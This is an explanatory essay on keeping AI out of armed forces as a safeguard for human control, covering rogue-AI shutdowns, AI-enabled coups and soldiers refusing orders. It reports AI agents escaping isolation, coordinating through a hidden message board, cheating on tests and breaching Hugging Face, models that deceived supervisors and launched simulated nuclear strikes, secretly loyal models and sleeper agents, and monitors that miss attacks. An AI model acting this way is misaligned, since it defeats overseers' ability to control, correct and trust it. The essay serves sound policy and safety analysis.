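# Keeping AI out of the military as a safeguard for human control

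## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from planning fuel deliveries to choosing and attacking targets. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that global spending on it doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast that it will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. States have argued for more than a decade over the most controversial part of military AI, weapons that pick their own targets. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch points out that states have mostly treated the subject as a matter of humanitarian law, where one question is whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian.

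A smaller body of writing starts from a worry about power. On this view armed force is the last means by which people can overrule machines, or rulers who own machines. An army of people is then a safeguard, quite apart from how well it fights, and a society that automates its army gives the safeguard up. Hence the proposal to restrict military AI, or obstruct it, before other AI. Laid out as a chain, it runs like this:

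1. Whoever commands organised force can overrule everyone else.
2. While people fill the armed forces, they can disable harmful machines and refuse unlawful orders.
3. Military AI removes those people.
4. So governments should hold back military AI first, even if civilian AI goes on advancing.

Each link can be true in some cases and false in others. A government with an army can certainly overrule a company that owns a data centre, but it is less clear whether it could overrule a machine much more intelligent than its generals. Kyle Bogosian, a former artilleryman who opposes campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that a very advanced AI would have plenty of tools besides military weapons, including hacking, social manipulation and robots it built itself. The conclusion also needs two assumptions that are not on the list. Governments must be able to restrain military AI without restraining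 civilian AI, and a country that does so must not lose more through weakness against its rivals than it gains in safety.

### Where the pieces come from

The pieces of the argument come from political philosophy, arms-control essays, forum posts and research on coups, and no single text sets it out first. Several of the contributors would probably reject at least one of its steps.

The oldest idea behind the proposal is that rulers depend on the people who carry their weapons. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that an Egyptian sultan might drive his subjects like beasts, yet had to lead his own mamelukes "like men, by their opinion". Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the program ELIZA in 1966, was among the first critics of military AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, he stressed that AI is dual-use, meaning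 it serves both civilian and military ends, and thought that armies would inevitably adapt civilian advances. His warning complicates the proposal because it casts doubt on holding back military AI while civilian AI advances.

Human Rights Watch (2012) brought into the campaign against "killer robots" the worry that autocrats could turn machines, which feel no compassion for their victims, on their own people. In a 2013 TED talk (transcript on Amara), the novelist Daniel Suarez said that weapons needing very few people could re-centralise power and perhaps reverse a five-century trend toward democracy. *Near-Term Risk*, a response to the talk on the forum LessWrong, added that drones remove the risk of mutiny. It concedes that a Hitler can talk soldiers into terrible things, but he does have to persuade them, which he would not have to do with drones. The essay *Drones are about to upheave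 society in a way we haven't seen* argues that once robot armies cost less than infantry, mass protest stops working, whatever the public thinks.

Arms-control writers approached the idea by focusing on machines. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, the physicist Mark Gubrud wants a ban on machine decisions to kill, because he fears commanders will otherwise be in command only in name. More recently, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns against inviting AI into decisions about war, which it counts among the most critical that humanity can take. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) developed the old point about rulers and their soldiers into a study of how a small group could seize a state.

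One version of the argument is a reconstruction, because no early author seems to have put it in writing. In this version, people can tolerate powerful civilian machines because a human-run military could disable them if they turned harmful. The nearest early text is an essay in War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, by Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel in the college's class of 2017. Sullivan expected superintelligent AI to come from private firms whose interests differ from the state's, and he wanted national strategy to include hedges against a hostile one. But he did not propose restricting military AI. He also doubted that the hedges would work, because he expected a superintelligence to get round any physical or digital barrier, and he thought it would probably be best not to try to unplug it. These doubts are a serious objection to the reconstructed argument.

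### Two dangers, and who does the checking

The chain covers two dangers that need separate treatment, because different people do the checking in each.

An AI system may go rogue, meaning that it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and resists their attempts to stop it. If it runs in a civilian data centre, a government can act as a check by sending soldiers or police to shut it down. This works only if the soldiers or police obey and their weapons and communications do not depend on that system.

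When a faulty machine is part of the armed forces, one officer may be the only check on it. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to notify the leadership, distrusted the report and correctly declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) count his decision as an act of disobedience in a system that favoured protocol and efficiency, and they ask whether military AI can allow such acts. However, the system Petrov overruled was mistaken and was not working against him, so the episode is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors but much weaker evidence that they could stop a machine that resisted.

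The other danger comes from rulers, or would-be rulers, who no longer need human supporters. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, an illegal seizure of power in which AI does work that would otherwise need many supporters. Soldiers can resist a coup by refusing to fire. Civil servants can also refuse to keep the government running, and the population can strike, but Forethought expects AI workers to weaken those two checks as well.

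A society needs soldiers to carry out the government's orders against a rogue machine, but to refuse them when the danger is a usurper. The proposal therefore relies on human troops to judge which situation they are in, and nothing guarantees that they will judge well.

Technical remedies can also reduce one danger while increasing the other. If engineers learned to build military AI that never departed from its commander's wishes, the AI would not go rogue, but a usurper could command an army that always obeyed. For this reason, Forethought's analysis does not depend on whether anyone solves the problem of making AI do as people intend. If engineers instead built weapons able to refuse unlawful orders, a possibility that Holland Michel (2024) examines in *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, a usurper would face a check, but the state would own armed machines that sometimes resist their commanders.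 Both dangers can also occur in sequence, if a plotter takes power with AI systems that only pretend to serve him and later loses it to them.

### Four kinds of military AI

How much of the safeguard disappears depends on what the software does.

Logistics is the mildest case. The United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool in the late 1980s to plan the transport of personnel and supplies. According to Mishra and colleagues, its use in the 1990s was the American military's first significant use of AI. Such software replaces planners but not the soldiers who fight, so the claim that military AI removes the people who could refuse is mostly false here. It is still partly true, because staff who move ammunition can refuse too, and an army that cannot supply itself without its software would struggle to act against that software.

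A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 in partnership with Google, used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in large amounts of battlefield data. Such a system can keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each use of force before it happens. It may still fall short of meaningful human control, which requires people with the time, information and authority to refuse what a system proposes. An article in War Room predicts that officers who cannot keep up with machine-speed systems will bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI's recommendations or change its settings without permission. The result would be an illusion of human control, in which people are still present but their power to refuse is only a formality.

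An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Gubrud's IEEE Spectrum essay gives an old example, the CAPTOR mine, which was designed to launch a homing torpedo by itself at a passing submarine. Autonomous weapons fit the chain best, because nobody is left at the moment of attack who could refuse to carry it out. People disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Gubrud objects that the Pentagon classed its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile as merely "semi-autonomous", although the missile was to search a wide area and rely on its own computers to tell enemy ships from civilian ones.

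AI can also automate decisions higher up the chain of command. Fujimoto and Benz write that defence contractors already offer software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The American Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy uses AI to sort incoming information with growing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide faster, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate the command and communication systems for nuclear weapons. Commanders formally remain in charge under that strategy. But if software came to decide which units go where, it would affect who commands organised force. The machine, or whoever configured it, would hold part of the command, and soldiers lower down might see too little of the overall operation to recognise an order they should refuse.

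Some experiments have tested how language models behave in that role. Fujimoto and Benz review simulations in which models playing national decision-makers tended toward escalation, the growth of a dispute or limited clash into a larger or more destructive war. In one set of tests, some models deceived their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes against orders. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and the tests were all role-play. They show that such failures can occur, but not how often they would occur in a real headquarters.

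Fujimoto and Benz describe how armed forces could gradually replace people with machines without any government ever deciding that they should. Officers compare a human-operated capability with a faster and perhaps cheaper machine, and failing to adopt the machine comes to look irresponsible. After enough of these choices, operations become too complex for anyone to oversee. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that the threat motivating these choices may be partly imaginary, since the firms that sell the tools have reason to exaggerate what the other side is doing.

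### What "holding back" can mean

Almost nobody expects a ban on all military AI. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and judge a complete ban unlikely because the technology is so widely available. Practical proposals therefore cover only particular uses. The digital-rights group EFF wrote in 2018 that machine learning has many potential uses in the armed forces, but that there is good reason to keep it out of target selection and fire control.

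The most widely supported version of the proposal is a treaty. Human Rights Watch and the 270 civil society organisations of Stop Killer Robots want it to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might have a selfish reason to sign such a treaty, because each could prefer that the other's forces stay under human authority, since an enemy officer may be less dangerous than an enemy machine.

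The difficulty is verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement exists for what a piece of software will do.

A country can pass laws without waiting for others. Suarez proposed legislation to ban robots with lethal autonomy. Forethought's proposals are less sweeping and work partly through procurement, the rules by which a state buys its equipment. Forethought proposes that armed forces should buy AI systems from several providers, and that no single person should direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. Such rules are meant to preserve the check on rulers in another form while allowing automation.

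Suppliers and researchers can also refuse. They have leverage because modern AI weapons use models that began in civilian settings, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) observes. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and also power commercial assistants, are especially important. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of theirs but have since lifted the bans, so companies can reverse a refusal that rests only on their own policy.

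The remaining form is sabotage, which most advocates of restriction reject in favour of treaties, laws and purchasing rules. It appears mainly in writing on strategy between states. Fujimoto and Benz describe a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) discuss more violent ways to stop advanced AI, including nuclear strikes on research centres and electromagnetic pulses that would wreck unshielded electronics. They call these methods impractical and morally unacceptable. Both discussions concern advanced AI in general, so a state that followed either course would probably have to strike civilian laboratories and data centres, which the proposal would leave alone.

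## Could a human-run military shut down civilian machines?

The best reason to think that soldiers could stop AI is that it runs on physical equipment. A model needs chips, the chips need electricity and cooling, and people reach the model through cables. The largest models run in data centres, which are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of power. Soldiers do not need to understand the model to cut the power line to such a building, occupy its control room, carry off the chips or blow up the cooling plant.

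Shutting machines down is also easier than keeping them running. A data centre needs power, cooling and a network connection, so the military would have to disable only one of them. An AI that doesn't control robots would need human help to repair a transformer or refuel a backup generator. Some of the infrastructure is highly concentrated. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American think tank RAND, cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through one collection of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia.

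Most emergencies would not call for soldiers. A company's own technicians can switch off a faulty system, and police can enter the building if the company refuses. Armed forces are needed when the owner or the system resists with more force than the police can handle, or when many sites have to be shut down at once. They are mainly a last resort for use at home, because attacking a rival state's data centres could start a war. Supporters of military AI also doubt that an army without it would be strong enough to act. But if the system runs at a few known domestic sites and the army obeys its orders, the case for a military shutdown is strong.

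### What a shutdown needs

For a military to shut down civilian machines, somebody has to notice the threat, and somebody with authority has to decide to act. People must then locate the machines, cut their power or network connections, and keep them off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control in general as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that repeats until the goal is met. A shutdown has to work the same way, because after each cut somebody must check whether the system is still running elsewhere.

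A real incident in July 2026 went through most of these steps, although company staff, not soldiers, carried them out. OpenAI was testing several of its models on difficult hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, meaning that they took actions on computers by themselves, and many were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet through a shared internal service, used it as a message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

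People at OpenAI noticed parts of this long before the break-in. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and responders traced it to the message board, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The leaders who handled the crash did not know that the message board existed, and they let the tests resume after repairs. The main failure was therefore the decision to let the tests continue, and it happened partly because one group did not know what another knew.

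The repairs also show why keeping machines off is a separate step from shutting them down. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Two companies stopped the agents. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and responded to the intrusion largely with the help of its own AI. It closed the routes the agents had used, removed the agents, rebuilt the affected systems and told law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on July 19, after another alert, but did not connect its own agents with the break-in until the next day. It later quarantined the weights (the numbers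 that make up a trained model) of the main model involved. The incident did not test military force. It is also poor evidence about a system that resists shutdown, since OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to cheating, persistence on impossible tasks and goals they picked up from one another.

The incident has led to demands for better off switches, including *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Companies are working on them. Under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But results from Anthropic, another AI company, suggest that detection is still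 unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

An army would have less access to the evidence than the company, and would probably have to wait for the company to alert it. Exercises at RAND give some idea of what might happen next. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and the power and water supply, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The players did not know at first who was responsible. They thought the US should respond militarily if it was China but cooperate quickly with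 China if it was a rogue AI, and they saw little chance of doing both.

One week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world. Many players thought an effective response might by then be almost impossible. The designers had written the spread into the scenario, so this pessimism is partly a product of the exercise. The players' concerns about locating and disconnecting machines apply more widely. In every session, they questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown of machines connected to the physical world. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

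A government could prepare for the search by recording who buys advanced chips and where the chips end up. To make shutdown easier, some players wanted physical switches built into each machine, since an attacker might disable a software switch. Players in two sessions worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. A government that could switch off everyone's machines would have a new way to control its opponents, so switches meant to stop rogue AI could also help someone seize power illegitimately.

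The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has proposed chips that stop working unless they hold a valid authorisation. They would be most useful for keeping machines off, because a seized or disconnected site could not restart without authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but they are not yet secure against sophisticated tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the technology into all such chips.

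### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer's study assumes that an early shutdown has failed and that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human well-being on a catastrophic scale. He considers only options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, quickly and with global reach. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres or bombing them, though he looked at bombing briefly and judged it hard to do on a global scale. The study therefore tests the worst case, and its results do not count against a quick shutdown of a few known sites. He told Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

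In the most violent option, the United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics on the ground. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, which puts about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and can destroy small components connected to it. An explosion less than 100 kilometres up can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 warheads. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150, with pauses of unknown length between explosions while the atmosphere recovered.

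Even then the data centres might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside it tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse would be more likely to damage the electricity grid. This could cut off the AI's power, but it would also cripple the people fighting it, and a system with shielded robots or good backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer treats the pulse as an absolute last resort and doubts that it is viable. Of his three options, it most clearly requires an armed force.

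The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. One way is to attack the routing system, which networks use to tell each other where to send data. If all the largest networks withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of those networks are probably based outside the United States. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day without the root servers. People need the names, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

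The remaining method is to physically disconnect the internet. By one count there are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks exchange traffic, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The rest could still move over satellites and private lines, so this would slow a rogue AI without cutting it off. None of the three methods would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to find them without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety, industrial plants and the armed forces themselves.

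The third option is to use other AI against the rogue. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue's copies and delete them. Its builders could give it whole data centres, while the rogue might have to rely on whatever machines it could break into. But a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape control, and a tightly restricted one might lose. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. They would also do less damage to infrastructure.

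That ranking is a problem for the proposal to keep AI out of the military. A hunter/killer AI run by the armed forces would be military AI, so a strict ban would rule out the most promising of the three last resorts. Civilian agencies could run it instead, but then soldiers would no longer do the overruling. Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with partners before a crisis. If he is right, a human-run army is most useful as a safeguard early on, while the system to be shut down is still in few places.

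### Copies in many places

A rogue system might not stay in a few places for long. Vox points out that the models behind Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a system trying to avoid shutdown could quickly copy itself to any server it could reach.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models separate tasks that self-replication would require, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. Models succeeded at many of these tasks in controlled settings, which makes dispersal a serious possibility. But completing the tasks one at a time is much easier than spreading across the real internet while people try to stop it. The tests did not involve military force, so they don't show how well copies would survive a determined search.

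Even a force that rarely fails at any one site will probably miss at least one if there are enough sites and the outcome at each is independent of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers have a 99 percent chance of shutting down each site. Their chance of shutting down every site is about 37 percent with 100 sites (0.99^100) and under 1 percent with 500. To have a 99 percent chance of shutting down all 500, they would need a success rate of about 99.998 percent at each site.

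The sites would not really be independent, which could raise or lower the chance of a complete shutdown. Suppose the only possible failure is that the order doesn't get through, which happens one time in a hundred. Each site still has a 0.99 chance of going down, but they all go down together, so the chance of a complete shutdown is also 0.99, whether there are 100 sites or 500. In the other 1% of cases, every site keeps running. Suppose instead that the army is always one team short, so that one site in 100, chosen at random, stays on. Each site again has a 0.99 chance of going down, but a complete shutdown never happens. A system that reacted to the first raids by moving its copies would create a similar problem.

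An advocate of the proposal can reply that a shutdown does not have to be complete. Powerful models need a lot of advanced hardware, and a few copies on scattered computers might run too slowly to do much harm. Soldiers can also return to the sites they missed. If a second round of raids had the same success rate, the chance of clearing all 500 sites would rise from under 0.01 to about 0.95. The reply is good as long as the remaining copies cannot copy themselves faster than people remove them. It weakens as dangerous models need less hardware, because there are more places to search and each remaining copy can do more.

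### Machines that people cannot do without

A government might be able to shut down an AI system but not dare to. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on the system, turning it off could kill people, even if the system did not resist. The players in the RAND exercises faced this problem. They wanted to take emergency measures but could not tell how these would affect the economy and society, so they asked for better estimates. They also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

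Dependence on civilian AI could also delay the decision to shut it down. A shutdown is easier to justify when the danger is obvious, but a system that many services rely on may do its damage gradually, and shutting it down becomes more disruptive with every month of waiting. By the time the danger is obvious, the army may also depend on civilian AI for its fuel, pay and communications.

The best reply is that governments can limit the dependence in advance. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four exercises wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. A country that had such backups, and practised using them, could switch off one provider or region at a time. If the alternative really were a catastrophe, even a long outage would be the lesser harm. But keeping AI out of the armed forces would not create these backups. They would have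 to come from rules for hospitals, banks and power companies, and the proposal is meant to let civilian AI keep advancing. To meet this objection, it would also need some restrictions on how civilians use AI.

### Officers whom a machine can mislead

Officers act on reports, and a capable system could forge them. Petrov's false alarm was an easier case, because nobody had forged it. In the RAND exercises, almost everything depended on who the players thought was responsible. A rogue AI that planted evidence of a Chinese attack might therefore get the armed forces to prepare for a war with China while it continued to spread. It could also persuade officers, for example, that it was harmless or that they needed its help against a worse enemy.

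Advocates can answer that some measures make sense whoever is responsible. The players' "no-regret options" included isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. A forged clue about China would not change the case for either. Governments can also authorise several people to order a shutdown, so that a machine would have to deceive all of them.

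OpenAI's 30-minute rule suggests another protection. The activity stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, so a machine cannot avoid a shutdown just by keeping people unsure. An army could copy this rule for reversible steps, such as disconnecting a building from the network. Applying it to bombing would be reckless, because a false alarm would lead the army to destroy something that nobody could restore. Petrov was right to wait because the next step might have been nuclear war.

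These rules help most when people already suspect that something is wrong. They help much less against a system that prevents people from raising the alarm, because human judgement in the army is of little use if nobody asks the army to act. Anthropic's test results suggest that such a system is a realistic worry.

### Weapons that contain no AI

The last objection is that an army can be vulnerable to AI even if it does not use any. Missiles, aircraft and radios have contained computers for decades, and armies send orders over networks. A civilian AI system that was good at hacking, as some commercial models already are, might block those orders, forge them or take over weapons that contain no AI. Players in one of the RAND exercises expected a rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and concluded that the government could not rely on its ordinary channels. An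 army that could not trust the orders it received would find it hard to carry out even a simple raid on a data centre.

The usual answer is to harden the systems that matter. Armies can keep command networks physically separate from the internet, require two people to turn keys before a weapon will fire, and practise passing orders by courier or in person. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that gives an optimistic view of protecting American critical infrastructure, even from a superintelligence. According to the essay, defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against a hostile state, or a company that used an obedient AI to seize power. Hardening therefore has an advantage over measures that reduce one of these dangers while increasing the other.

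The Hugging Face incident shows how such isolation can fail. OpenAI had cut many of its agents off from the internet but left them one shared service for installing software, and they got out through it. A network with no outside link at all would be much harder to escape from or break into. But armies also need to install software, replace parts and talk to suppliers, and each of these is a reason to make an exception.

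Advocates still have a reasonable case that leaving AI out makes an army easier to defend, because the chain of command has less complicated software and more points at which a person has to act before an order is carried out. An attacker who seizes the radio network of a human-run army still has to get soldiers to believe the orders, whereas one who seizes the control system of a robot army may already control its weapons. But for an army meant to overrule a hostile machine, securing its communications and existing weapons is at least as urgent as restricting AI, and a country could ban military AI completely without securing either.

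## Human soldiers as a check on those who command them

A ruler who wants to shut down a parliament needs people to fly the helicopters, hold the doors and perhaps shoot. Any of them can refuse, or work so slowly that the operation fails, and a ruler who expects this may never give the order. Many real cases over a long period support this half of the argument, whereas no army has yet been sent against a rogue AI.

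Jason Jordan's *The Deepest Check to Despotism* bases the argument on conscience. Jordan thinks the final limit on a despot is what his soldiers are personally willing to do. Despots have long looked for ways around this limit, and many recruited guards from other peoples or religions, who were loyal to a paymaster and had no ties to the public. The Bourbon kings kept Swiss regiments outside Paris, the Byzantine emperors had their Varangian Guard, and the Ottoman sultans had their Janissaries. Jordan thinks an army of machines, serving whoever owns the controls, would take this practice further than any of these forces did.

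The hired guards were less reliable than this suggests. The Mamluks took Egypt for themselves in 1250, and the Janissaries deposed and killed Sultan Osman II in 1622. Soldiers without ties to the public still had interests of their own, so the ruler had to keep them content. A ruler would not have to keep an obedient machine content, which makes Jordan's comparison stronger. Jordan worries about obedient machines. He does not expect states to build robots that make up their own minds, because such robots might disobey.

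### The 2013 debate

*Near-Term Risk*, the forum essay about drones and mutiny, drew a long argument on LessWrong. One participant objected that human soldiers in Vietnam, Bosnia and Iraq committed atrocities nobody had ordered, which a drone would never commit unprompted, and that a drone can keep a permanent record of its orders. He wanted drones to be accountable rather than banned. Another answered that those soldiers saw their victims as the enemy, which is harder when the victims are their own countrymen. Both points can be true, since robots might commit fewer crimes in a foreign war and still be better tools for a coup at home.

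A different sceptic thought that drones would barely change the odds, perhaps from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent, because the orders that soldiers would refuse are mostly orders that current commanders don't want to give. The best reply was that a decent president might build the robot army and then hand it to his successors. The participant who made this argument assumed that each election has a 5 percent chance of producing someone whom such power would turn into a tyrant, then added up the chances over a lifetime of elections and got 62.5 percent. Adding overstates the risk, and the correct figure for the same dozen or so elections is about 47 percent (1 − 0.95^12.5). The 5 percent was a guess, so neither total is reliable, but a government that automates its army still has to consider everyone who will command it later.

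### Forethought's three routes

The drones of 2013 were dangerous only because they obeyed their operators. Forethought's April 2025 study considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does. These capabilities went far beyond anything that existed at the time. The study describes three ways such AI could help a small group take power.

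A leader could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to him. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since armed robots would attract a lot of scrutiny, and it worries more about vague rules that officials write in a hurry. In its example, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the makers train them to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. In some cases, the robots carry out illegal orders. Even a robot that put the law first could make the wrong decision, because it would have less information than a soldier about recent events and a plotter could feed it false news.

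The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace most of his employees with AI and order it to build new models that are secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until some of them passed the army's tests and ended up controlling its weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that slipping it into a prominent system unnoticed would be very hard. It expects secret loyalties to become easier to insert as AI takes over AI development and fewer people are left to notice.

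Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might use it to hack an army's robots, or to design and build weapons before anyone could react. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company that has become too powerful, and the chief executive orders his robot workforce to make an army of tiny drones. He would not have to defeat the whole military, because in past coups a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

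Keeping AI out of the armed forces would block openly loyal robot soldiers, and it would give secretly loyal ones no army to infiltrate. It would do much less to stop a company from building its own force, because the factories and the AI would both be civilian until the last moment. Human soldiers might still fight back, but they could be badly outmatched. The proposal would also need rules for civilian industry to cover this route. Forethought recommends close oversight of any automated factory that could quickly switch to making weapons.

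Forethought's rules for the military go further than buying from several suppliers and capping the force that one person commands. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should pass through human subordinates or need the approval of several officials, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Each weapon should have a human-controlled off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Forethought also wants military AI to follow the law.

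One more speculative rule, close to the proposal to keep soldiers human, would bar autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising against the government. Soldiers could still refuse to help a usurper when he most needed them, and the armed forces could automate for foreign wars. But the robots would still exist. Forethought warns that such a rule could have dangerous exceptions that nobody thought of, and a leader planning a coup would have a strong reason to remove it.

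### South Korea, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and accused the opposition of anti-state activities. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly and more soldiers to the National Election Commission. Enough lawmakers got into the Assembly building to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, which ended about six hours after it began. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives much of the credit to lower-ranking soldiers who disobeyed orders.

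Most of the disobedience was slow and quiet. The soldiers at the election commission had orders to take its servers but believed the orders were illegal. According to The Korea Times (2024), they delayed by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store until the Assembly had voted, and nobody removed a server. A lawmaker quoted by the newspaper called this passive resistance by soldiers who had "essentially refused orders".

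Delays mattered at the Assembly too. The Asia News Network column *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the lawmakers could not have voted if the helicopters carrying the special forces had arrived 40 minutes earlier, if troops of the Capital Defense Command had crossed the bridge to the building, and if the special forces had promptly obeyed the order to drag the lawmakers out. It credits the field commanders; the generals tried to carry out most of Yoon's orders. The column suggests that commanders in their forties may think differently about democracy from generals in their fifties. The field commanders also had to face the lawmakers and the crowd, which may have mattered as much.

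The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, carried out Yoon's orders, and South Korea's Constitutional Court later found that he clearly knew they were unlawful, Newsday reports. The court removed him from office for sending hundreds of officers to the Assembly to try to keep lawmakers out, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). So knowing that an order is illegal isn't always enough to make someone refuse it.

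The plan also failed because citizens filled the streets and the constitution let the Assembly end martial law quickly by vote. But ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar vote. The 2024 vote worked because soldiers, police and officials accepted it. They had carried out their earlier orders half-heartedly, which a robot unit would have had no reason to do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats the case as a warning, because commanders' refusals probably prevented something worse, and AI that is unconstrained or personally loyal to a leader would remove that protection.

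South Korea is trying to make refusal easier. Its military law requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders, so those who stalled in 2024 took a personal risk. Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* describes a planned revision of the law, which would give soldiers a legal basis for challenging legally doubtful orders. The Defense Ministry is also considering a list of orders that soldiers could refuse, including those connected with an illegal declaration of martial law.

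### Other refusals, and troops who obeyed

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle forbade soldiers to obey them in a broadcast that many conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Many of these conscripts refused to cooperate with the rebels, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out with a large crowd around him, and the coup failed on its third day.

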